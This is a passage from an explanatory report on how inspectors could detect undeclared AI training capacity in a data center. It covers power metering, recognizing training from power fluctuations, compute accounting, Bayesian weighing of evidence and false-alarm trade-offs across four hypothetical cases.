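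### Choosing and placing the instruments

| Instrument | Where it goes | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a main feeder | At the switchgear, on every feed into the halls | Total power | One added rack disappears in ordinary variation |
| Power meter on a row or rack | On each busway or rack feed, including second feeds | Power of one row or rack | The building needs many of them |
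| Clamp-on flow meter with two thermometers | On straight lengths of the supply and return pipes | Heat carried by the liquid | Needs the pipe dimensions and the coolant mixture |
| Thermal camera | In the aisles and on the roof | Which equipment is warm | Gives no figure in megawatts |
| Microphone | Beside racks and outdoor fans | Changes in fan speed | Fans also speed up in hot weather, and some racks have none |

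Power meters are more sensitive when they cover less equipment. A new 140 kW rack is easy to miss in the building's total, but it would raise the reading on a previously unused busway from zero to 140 kW. Meters near the accelerators also leave less power used by other equipment to subtract. If the inspector knows the 2 MW used by storage, networks and ordinary servers only to within 10 percent, the uncertainty is 200 kW, equal to the power of 160 accelerators. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, while metering individual chips may require changes to the server design and thousands of devices.

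A clamp-on flow meter can measure coolant flow without anyone cutting the pipe. Two sensors strapped to the outside send ultrasound through the liquid in both directions, and the difference in travel time gives the speed of the flow. The pipe must be full and free of bubbles, and the reading is more reliable far from bends and pumps. For the 33 cm pipe in Case 1, ten diameters of straight pipe would be 3.3 meters. The heat calculation also depends on the coolant mixture. Coolant with one-quarter propylene glycol holds about 5 percent less heat per kilogram than plain water, so an inspector who used the figure for water would overestimate the heat.

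Thermal cameras and microphones are better for deciding where to look. A warm rack in a row that the operator declared empty needs an explanation, but a liquid-cooled rack can be running even if its surface is cool. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) list both instruments among the sensors that inspectors could place outside the chips, but they study only power because every operation uses energy.

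The inspector also has to decide whose readings to trust. The utility's billing meter is outside the operator's control, but the utility may belong to the government whose compliance is in question. Meters in the operator's management system are convenient, and the inspector can test them by clamping a portable meter around the same cable for a day. To rely on readings between visits, an inspectorate needs its own meters, in enclosures that reveal tampering.

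Operators also have concerns about a foreign device on their power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could check a random sample of the meters for unauthorized functions. Inspectors could read the stored data on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do, so the meters would not need to transmit anything.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

Accelerators training the same model draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange results. Thousands of them do this at the same moment, so the dips add up. Inference usually produces a less regular pattern because users' requests arrive at different times.

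*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. The team, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, found that most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The largest jobs can make a single data center's power draw swing by tens of megawatts. Power dips for longer when a job pauses to save its progress.

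Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) put the typical drop in power at about 30 percent while accelerators exchange results (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). In the invented building, a job running on all 8,000 accelerators would therefore make the servers' power draw fall from 10 MW to about 7 MW and recover, perhaps once a second.

A fast power meter might therefore reveal Case 4, which hardly changes the average load. Before the operator joins the networks, four separate jobs would each make the load swing by about 0.75 MW, each with its own rhythm. A single job on the joined network would make the load swing by 3 MW in one rhythm. But four separate rhythms wouldn't prove to the inspector that the networks were still separate, because the operator might be running four jobs on a joined network. Low-communication training could also leave each group with its own rhythm.

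The share of the power rating left unused at peak, which determines how far operators can oversubscribe power, may also help distinguish training from inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which this margin was about 3 percent for training and about 21 percent for inference. An operator can change the margin by limiting the chips' power, so it is weak evidence of what the chips are doing.

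### How protecting the grid weakens the signal

Grid operators dislike these swings. According to NVIDIA, generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can also match the natural frequency of a long transmission line or a turbine shaft and make it vibrate more strongly.

Choukse and colleagues cite North American Electric Reliability Corporation records of a January 2019 incident in which power swings of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations in the grid. The oscillations stopped only when operators took the unit offline. They did no serious damage, but the largest training jobs could produce larger power swings. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a data center's load can change and how much it can fluctuate at particular frequencies.

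Operators can meet such limits with filler work, like the dummy calculations in Meta's cluster. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which slowed the main job by less than 5 percent and could raise an accelerator's power draw to its full rating. Filler work wastes electricity and makes an inspector's energy-based estimate of useful computing too high.

NVIDIA's GB200 has a similar function in hardware. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip holds that level after its work stops. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rating, the function increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Turning it on could therefore raise the meter readings noticeably even if the operator had added no accelerators.

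Energy storage, which charges during the dips and discharges during the peaks, wastes less electricity. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for it, because the conversion to direct current already happens there. With storage in the rack, inspectors' meters on the busways would record only the smoothed load.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated how well their method detects training when the power draw is smoothed. When the power-delivery equipment removed half of the swing at the training frequency, the share of training runs detected fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90 to 100 percent, the share detected fell to between 45 and 63 percent for some frequencies. The GB200's highest minimum-power setting would reduce a 30 percent drop in power to about 10 percent, a reduction of two-thirds, so some signal should remain. Energy storage large enough to flatten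 the load completely could remove the signal.

An inspector can still measure the power swings from training by placing a meter between such an energy store and the accelerators, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with those swings. If the store is inside the rack, the meter must go there too. Smoothing equipment is not evidence of concealment, because a utility may have required it.

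### Recognizing training from power data

Researchers have tried to recognize training with sensors at several distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used the monitoring built into the accelerators in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia accelerator models. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from these examples distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

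These readings come through the operator's own system, which is their main weakness for an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future hardware will prevent the operator from altering the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy in a test that used models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

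The researchers also recorded disguised training, which ran 28 to 69 percent slower than ordinary training. After being trained on other disguises, the method detected three of the four kinds of disguise at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the hardest kind 48 to 88 percent of the time, which rose to at least 98 percent when the researchers added a rule for the dip. An inspectorate would still need a sensor on each accelerator it wanted to check. The result also comes from a single device. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an H200.

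Kimpson and colleagues' method is much more practical because it works with a meter on the supply to a whole facility. It tracks the regular rise and fall in power draw during training, even when the pace drifts, as happens when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It also detected every run in a test where training's share of the AI load was as low as 20 percent. In the invented building, a 20 percent share would be a job using about 2 MW, or 1,600 accelerators.

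The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The 5- to 15-minute intervals at which utilities commonly compare planned and actual use are far too long. Even with a suitable meter, a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day in a building where nothing was being hidden. The researchers therefore combine the windows into one test. Over a full day, this test detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguises they tried, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day.

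These figures may be too optimistic for real buildings. The researchers had no measurements from a whole facility and built their own model of how inference uses power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes that the power recordings behind such research are usually isolated or unreleased. The method also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3 seconds. DeepSeek-V3's training steps took about 20 seconds, so the method might miss a similar job unless the inspector used longer recordings.

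Other activities can produce a similar rhythm. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can alternate between computing and data transfer, as can some scientific programs. A chip's power controller can also cause regular fluctuations. A detection therefore gives the inspector a reason to ask what was running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that recognizing activity from power alone is likely to be difficult if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. It says the task is more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code, because they could then collect correctly labeled examples from the same equipment.

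### Accounting for the computing

Recognizing training doesn't show how much computing took place. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much computing the chips did and subtracts the work that the operator can prove. Anything left over needs an explanation. They describe three ways to do this accounting.

One method is to use power meters to count the hours that chips were active, then calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken. In 30 days, the hypothetical building's 8,000 accelerators could provide 5.76 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator proves that the chips performed 5 × 10^24 operations of permitted work. If the inspector assumes that they ran at 50 percent of peak speed, this work accounts for 2.8 million chip-hours.

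If the chips actually ran at 40 percent, the work took 3.5 million chip-hours, and an honest operator could not explain 0.7 million of them. At the assumed 50 percent, those 0.7 million hours would allow 1.25 × 10^24 operations, more than the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If the inspector assumed a lower speed to avoid such false alarms, a more efficient operator would have spare hours it did not have to explain.

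A second way is to convert the measured energy into a number of operations. This is difficult because the energy an operation uses varies with the precision of the numbers, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and the chip's voltage. An inspector who expects the declared work to use 10 MW, give or take 10 percent, has to accept a reading of 11 MW. If the work needed only 9 MW, the other 2 MW could power about 14 additional racks.

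Kimpson and colleagues studied this method and calculated the most undeclared computing that could be consistent with a power record. Their measurements on Nvidia A100s gave a worst case of 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because undeclared work might use a faster number format. If the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and several other restrictions applied, the limit fell to 5.9 percent, equivalent to about 470 of the building's accelerators. Both results assume a perfect meter and proof that the declared work took place, so energy measurements alone give only a loose limit.

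The remaining way is to check, hour by hour, that the pattern of power use matches the declared work. The inspectorate could run a sample of the work on similar, trusted equipment and compare the two power recordings. This comparison could be combined with the chip-hour count and might reveal that the operator is running a more efficient program than it declared. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might compress a workload into fewer hours while preserving its pattern, and that researchers still need to test how feasible this is.

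### What one visit misses

The 50 racks of Case 1 draw 7 MW only at full load. If idle racks draw a quarter of full power (an assumed figure), they add 1.75 MW, which could be within the building's normal daily range. Racks switched off add nothing. An inspector who finds idle racks can ask the operator to run them at full load and watch the meters, but this doesn't help with racks the inspector hasn't found.

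Measurements can also miss the training if they are taken on the wrong days. Suppose the new racks train a model for 60 days of the year. A one-day visit at a random time has about a 16 percent chance of falling on one of those days, and ten such visits have an 83 percent chance of including at least one. If the operator knows the date in advance, the chance may be much lower. Baker and colleagues recommend measurements that are either randomly timed or too frequent for an operator to reduce the load each time.

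A sealed energy counter is a cheap improvement that records the total energy used since the last visit, like a household electricity meter. Running the new racks for 60 days would add about 10,000 MWh. If the building averaged 10 MW before, that would raise its annual energy use by more than 11 percent. The counter couldn't show when the extra use occurred or rule out ordinary growth, but it would record the use even when no inspector was present.

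Continuous metering also gives the dates. It helps with Case 3 too, where the building gets faster chips but still draws 10 MW, so meter readings from before and after the work match. Technicians have to shut down the 1,000 servers to replace them, so meters on the busways would record each row's power falling to zero and then resuming with a different arrangement of loads. Even a quick swap of compute trays in existing racks would cause a series of short outages, although ordinary repairs cause them too.

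| Change | One reading during a visit | Continuous metering on each row |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, racks running | About 7 MW more | Also shows when they started |
| Case 1, racks off during the visit | No change | Shows any earlier use |
| Case 2, racks running | About 28 MW more | Also shows each stage of the expansion |
| Case 3 | Total about the same | Outages during the replacement, then new loads on each row |
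| Case 4 | At most about 0.4 MW more | Possibly one strong rhythm where there were four |

More detailed records also reveal more about the operator's business. The baseline record would contain only hourly or daily totals to protect the operator's training schedule, but these don't show the rhythm that distinguishes training from inference. Faster readings would be easy to store, since two a second amount to only 63 million a year. One compromise is to store and analyze them in a sealed device on site and release only daily totals and any alarms.

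Continuous monitoring is useful only if the record has no long gaps. At the 40 percent of peak assumed earlier, the existing 8,000 accelerators could perform more than 5 × 10^24 operations during a three-week meter failure. If electricity and heat had separate recorders and one failed, the inspector could use the other to estimate the load during the gap.

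## Judging the evidence as a whole

By the end of a visit, the inspector has a list of differences between the building and its baseline record. Most of them could have innocent explanations, and some additions of training capacity would leave very few differences to find. The inspector has to decide how strong the evidence from each difference is, and whether several have the same cause.

### Comparing the signatures

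The table applies the two tests to every signature in the invented building. It assumes an accurate baseline record, access to every room, and new racks that draw 140 kW each.

In the "Hard to hide?" column, "Yes" means that an addition the size of Case 1 or smaller must produce the signature. "Conditional" means that it must do so only under the condition in the second column. "If large" means that only additions bigger than Case 1 must produce the signature, and "No" means that an addition of any size could avoid producing it.

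In the last column, "Very" means that ordinary growth or maintenance often produces the signature, "Partly" means that only a few other activities do, and "Little" means that innocent explanations are rare or easy to check.

| Signature | Smallest addition that must produce it | Commonest innocent explanation | Hard to hide? | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit transformers | About 8 MW (57 racks) with no reserve; about 29 MW (207 racks) with a full 2N reserve | Replacement, added redundancy | If large | Very |
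| Larger grid connection or on-site turbines | About 8 MW, if the existing connection was sized for 20 MW of IT power | Ordinary cloud growth | If large | Very |
| New central UPS equipment or generators | None | Replacement | No | Very |
| Larger or additional rack feeds | One rack, unless suitable feeds are already in place | Other dense computing | Conditional | Partly |
| Storage that smooths power swings | None | Protection against grid disturbances | No | Partly |
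| 800-volt direct-current supply | None | Other dense computing | No | Partly |
| CDUs | One rack, if it is liquid-cooled | Scientific computing | Conditional | Partly |
| New coolant pipes | One liquid-cooled rack, unless it uses a liquid-to-air CDU | Rear-door heat exchangers, extra room air units | Conditional | Very |
| New chillers or dry coolers | About 8 MW with no reserve; about 12 MW (83 racks) with two spare chillers | Replacement, ordinary cloud growth | If large | Very |
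| Floor reinforcement | None | Batteries, storage racks | No | Very |
| Racks in positions recorded as empty | One rack, unless the new boards go into existing racks | Ordinary servers and storage | Conditional | Very |
| Accelerators missing from the baseline record | One accelerator in a full count; one rack in ten if the inspector opens 27 of 250 | Repairs and spares | Yes | Little |
| New scale-out fabric links | One rack, if it is to train with others | Large-scale inference, scientific computing | Conditional | Partly |
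| Third network tier | None | Easier placement of jobs | No | Little |
| Fast links between groups that had none | One cable per group, if it is in place during the visit | Shared storage | Conditional | Partly |
| New fiber into the building | None | Backups, customers' data | No | Very |
| Higher power on a row meter | One rack, while it is running | Busier servers | Conditional | Very |
| More heat than metered electricity | About 1.4 MW (ten racks), running on a supply without a meter | Meter error | Conditional | Very |
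| A single strong training rhythm in the power draw | None | One large job on the existing network | No | Partly |

Only the accelerators get an unconditional "Yes". Every other signature depends on what the building already contains or on which equipment the operator buys.

Transformers get a low grade, even though they are bulky and take a long time to arrive, because finding no new ones shows only that any addition is smaller than the spare capacity.

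A third network tier is graded "No" because the operator can join the groups in other ways, so an inspector who finds no third tier can't conclude that the groups are still separate. If the tier were there, it would be obvious, because the 256 extra switches in that design would fill 16 racks. It would also be hardly ambiguous, because the groups could then train together whatever the operator's reason for building it.

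Training capacity here means what the accelerators could do together, so the "Little" for accelerators stands even if the new ones only run finished models, as an operator might object. Their current use would matter under an agreement that exempts inference. The "Yes" holds only if the inspector's sample includes racks declared as storage or ordinary servers.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio combines both tests into one number by dividing the probability of an observation if capacity was added by its probability if none was. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Ratios above 1 support an addition, more strongly the higher they are, and ratios below 1 count against it.

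Suppose an inspector returns to the invented building and finds new unit transformers, several CDUs and a third network tier. The new tier alone establishes Case 4, because the four groups can now train together. The inspector must still find out whether the operator also added accelerators. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability if accelerators were added | Probability if not | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen |
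|---|---|---|---|---|
| New transformers | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| CDUs | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Third network tier | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

How hard a signature is to hide matters in the last column. Many additions need no new transformers, so an inspector who finds none learns little, and the ratio is close to 1. Most new accelerator racks need a CDU, so finding no CDU is much better evidence that the operator hasn't added racks.

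To use a ratio, the inspector needs a starting estimate, expressed as odds. A 5 percent chance that the operator added accelerators is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

Odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper on an early medical diagnosis program, states that ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. In this example, once we assume the operator did or didn't add accelerators, seeing one of the signs must not make the others any more likely. If the three signs met this condition, multiplying their ratios would give 4 × 8 × 5 = 160 and raise the odds to 160 to 19, or a probability of 89 percent.

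### When one refurbishment explains everything

A general refurbishment violates this condition. An operator who closes part of a hall for building work may use the closure to add backup transformers, prepare for liquid cooling and rebuild the network without buying any accelerators.

Suppose that operators who add no accelerators have a 10 percent chance of having refurbished since the last visit. A refurbishment produces each of the three signs with a probability of 80 percent, and without one each sign has a probability of about 2 percent. Each sign on its own still has a probability of 10 percent, as in the table. But the probability of seeing all three is now:

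0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.051

If the signs were independent, the innocent explanation would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of producing all three. Because they are not independent, the probability is about 50 times that.

The signs may also be correlated when the operator has added accelerators. If they are independent, the probability of seeing all three is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. It can't be higher than 0.4, because only 40 percent of additions involve new transformers. The combined ratio is therefore between 3 and 8 rather than 160, and the probability of added accelerators is between 14 and 29 percent rather than 89. At best, the three signs together provide about as much evidence as the CDUs alone.

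These results depend on the guesses behind them. If the chance of a refurbishment is 1 percent instead of 10, and everything else stays the same, the probability of added accelerators rises to between 62 and 80 percent. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) similarly reports that, in more general studies, tiny changes to the inputs sometimes changed a likelihood ratio drastically. An inspectorate shouldn't accuse anyone based on such a calculation. It is more useful for finding which guess affects the result most, in this case how often operators refurbish, so that inspectors can collect evidence about it.

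The starting estimate matters just as much. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes it as the decision maker's own, based on what they knew before seeing the evidence. A rival government that agreed on everything the inspector saw, but started at 50 percent instead of 5, would put the probability after the visit at 76 to 89 percent.

When there are many signs, a Bayesian network can help. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects and each arrow has probabilities attached. For this building, a box for "refurbishment" would have arrows to the transformers, the CDUs and the switches. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models a nuclear warhead inspection this way, using a design by the verification group at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The host country supplies a pool of measuring devices, and the visitors choose which ones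 to use and which to take away for checking, so a host that tampers with a device risks having that device checked.

Choosing racks at random is valuable in a data center for the same reason, and it also helps with the statistics. A refurbishment doesn't affect which racks the inspector picks, so what they find inside is separate evidence, and they can multiply its likelihood ratio by the others.

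### Running the four cases

A thorough inspector would detect the added capacity in Case 1. The 50 racks stand where the floor plan shows empty positions, and they need CDUs, heavy power feeds and about 7,200 fabric links. Any one of these would lead the inspector to open a rack. The inspector would learn nothing from the transformers and chillers. Air-cooled servers would need no CDUs, but they would fill even more rack positions. The inspector would know that the new accelerators were there but might still be unsure what they were doing.

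Case 2 produces nearly every signature in the table, and some would be visible from outside months before the first accelerator arrived. Ordinary cloud growth could also explain the outdoor equipment, so the inspector would still have to open racks. New transformers are the one major sign that could be missing, if the operator used up a full 2N reserve.

Someone who relied on total power readings or satellite images would probably miss Case 3. An inspector inside the hall would see the new layout at once and find unfamiliar accelerators in the first rack they opened. If the operator only swapped new boards into racks that were already liquid-cooled, the inspector would need serial numbers or delivery records to notice the change.

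Case 4 would leave the inspector unsure more often than the other cases. A full third tier is obvious, and tracing a few cables would almost certainly reveal a rearrangement into eight planes. But if each group needs only one cable for low-communication training, the inspector must find four cables among about 16,500. A random sample of 60 would include one of them about 1.4 percent of the time. Checking every route between the groups is far better, but it works only for cables that are plugged in on the day of the inspection. Where the groups share an optical circuit switch, the inspector can't settle the question by examining the cables.

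### Following up an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, use more intrusive methods, demand that the operator temporarily switch machines off, or impose partial penalties. They also point out that arms-control agreements have benefited from permanent commissions where experts from both sides could settle misunderstandings early.

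An inspector could sensibly start by requesting purchase and commissioning records for the transformers, CDUs and third tier. Commissioning is the testing that contractors do before they hand equipment over, and their report normally gives the test load. Suppose the new cooling loop was tested at 7 MW, but the racks connected to it can draw only 1 MW. The inspector would then ask what the other 6 MW is for. An operator who planned a refurbishment should have drawings, budgets and contracts from before the work began. Baker and colleagues note that documents can be forged, but that this is harder where employees can safely report violations.

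The inspector then checks the records against the baseline and the building itself. If the operator says that nine new transformers are a backup set, they should feed the same halls as the old ones through a second set of switchgear. If they instead feed a row that used to be empty, the operator's explanation is wrong.

Avellar proposes a similar routine for checks on exported chips. The company would upload its documents before the visit, inspectors would compare serial numbers on site, and the final report would list every discrepancy with the company's explanation and any correction the company proposes. Avellar also recommends checking the identities of those who receive the inspectors. In the US smuggling case involving replica servers, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

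Opening racks is the most informative step. If the inspector opens 27 of 250 racks at random and finds nothing undeclared, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05, assuming that any added accelerators would be in at least one rack in ten. The earlier estimate of 14 to 29 percent falls to between 1 and 2 percent. The rival government that started at 50 percent would still have an estimate of 14 to 28 percent and would probably want more racks opened.

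Interviews can help with changes that leave little physical evidence, such as new cabling. Electricians, pipe fitters and network technicians know what they connected and when, and the inspector can question them separately. Baker and colleagues think employees who had agreed on a false story might struggle to tell it convincingly, but they consider it unclear how reliable interviews are. They suggest limiting the questions to an agreed subject to protect trade secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that inspectors hold interviews on neutral ground and guarantee the employees' safety.

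If the records and racks are inconclusive, the inspector can leave meters on the suspicious rows for several weeks, or spend about as long counting all the accelerators. The IAEA does the equivalent of a recount at nuclear plants after some ambiguous findings, and Baker and colleagues quote the agency calling this "time consuming and costly".

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and would require the operator to switch off chips if the available methods can't provide enough assurance that they aren't doing prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices would then continually check that the chips stay off. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling all 8,000 would cost about $384,000 a day.

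### False alarms and missed additions

Inspectors who follow up every small discrepancy, rather than waiting for strong evidence, will miss fewer additions but bother many honest operators. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 visits over ten years, and 20 of the buildings have undeclared accelerators. The detection rates below are again illustrative.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Additions found | Additions missed | False alarms |
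|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 95%, with false alarms at 10% of honest buildings | 19 | 1 | 98 |
| Cautious: catches 70%, with false alarms at 1% of honest buildings | 14 | 6 | About 10 |

Under the sensitive rule, five out of six alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Opening 27 racks of four servers takes one team about 18 hours at ten minutes per server, so responding to 98 false alarms over the decade would take less than a year of one team's work. If each alarm instead led to a one-week shutdown of a building like this one, the false alarms would cost honest operators over $260 million. The sensitive rule makes sense for asking questions and opening racks, but a shutdown should require much stronger evidence.

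A simple formula makes the same point. The inspectorate should act if:

probability of an addition × cost of missing it > probability of no addition × cost of a false alarm

If missing an addition is 100 times as bad as opening racks for nothing, the inspector should open them whenever the probability of an addition is above 1 percent. If missing an addition is only twice as bad as a needless shutdown, that probability has to be above 33 percent to justify shutting the building down. The probability in the worked example is 14 to 29 percent, which would justify opening racks but not a shutdown.

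Governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they may not agree. War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, describes a dispute from early 1963 over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

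A false alarm can also expose a country's secrets. The same article warns that monitoring an AI cluster may reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and which buildings are used for national-security work. An innocent operator therefore has good reasons to resist a closer look, and the inspector shouldn't treat reluctance alone as a sign of guilt. Refusing access that the agreement guarantees is different, and Baker and colleagues note that the parties could make such a refusal a violation in itself.

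*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises AI verifiers to avoid worst-case thinking. Panda and McKeon write that the parties to an arms control agreement have to determine whether what they observe is consistent with the agreed limits. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and an AI agreement needs a similar definition of a significant addition. If the threshold is 50 racks, an inspector can accept some uncertainty about one, but if it is 16 H100-equivalents, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a single new rack far exceeds it.

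If the threshold is large, an operator could add ten racks a year and reach Case 1 in five years without ever making a significant addition. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the building with the original baseline record as well as the most recent one.

### How much inspections are worth

Baker and colleagues include inspections for undeclared clusters, design information verification and security cameras among 15 supplementary methods. They consider these methods either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent, even when done well. They still see some value in them, because evading one method can expose a violator to another. For example, an underwater data center would be invisible to satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal the project.

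Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about access. They write that physical inspections "can often substitute" for technology that isn't ready. They estimate that inspectors could be counting chips within a year, while secure location tracking built into the chips is at least two years away. Koopmanschap and Barten find on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals they compare, so relying on inspectors is close to the usual view.

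Scher and Thiergart disagree with Baker and colleagues mostly over how much an inspector with good access can achieve before better technology arrives. Like Baker and colleagues, they doubt that searching for secret data centers could be the main support of an agreement. Baker and colleagues, in turn, include inspections among their main methods for following a random sample of chips from the factory to the end of their lives. Both groups expect a determined government to try to deceive the inspectors.

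In Cases 1 and 2, the evidence favors Scher and Thiergart. The inspector needs no new technology to find 50 or 200 racks in a declared hall. Baker and colleagues say that under a simple cap on computing power, verifiers need only make sure there are no undeclared clusters, including inside known data centers. Opening racks checks for them directly, and monitoring network traffic wouldn't replace that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that verifiers can later check it against the declared work, but it leaves undeclared computers outside its scope.

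In Case 3, both sides are partly right. Physical access is enough to find the new racks, and Scher and Thiergart's proposed cameras could also show unauthorized chips being swapped in between visits. But the 8,000 old H100s have left the building, and only the chip tracking that Baker and colleagues favor would show where they went.

Case 4 supports Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cameras could also confirm that nobody has changed the limits on connections between chips. A camera might record a technician moving cables, but not a software command to an optical switch. To detect that command, verifiers would need trustworthy records of the traffic, and the devices needed for this are still largely undeveloped.

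Baker and colleagues argue that a government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. An operator who would be caught in Cases 1 to 3 could therefore choose Case 4, but Case 4 adds no accelerators, so it can't raise the building's total speed.

Inspections can be feasible and still be easy to fool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that finds no technological obstacle to periodic data-center inspections. It also cites a proposal for four levels of AI auditing, the highest of which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The people who proposed that level said it was not yet feasible. An annual visit to the invented building is much easier to arrange than that level of auditing, but it gives an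 operator much more time to make changes unseen.

An agreement can remove some of the difficulty by treating a whole site as one cluster, as the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* does. The inspector then doesn't need to detect Case 4.
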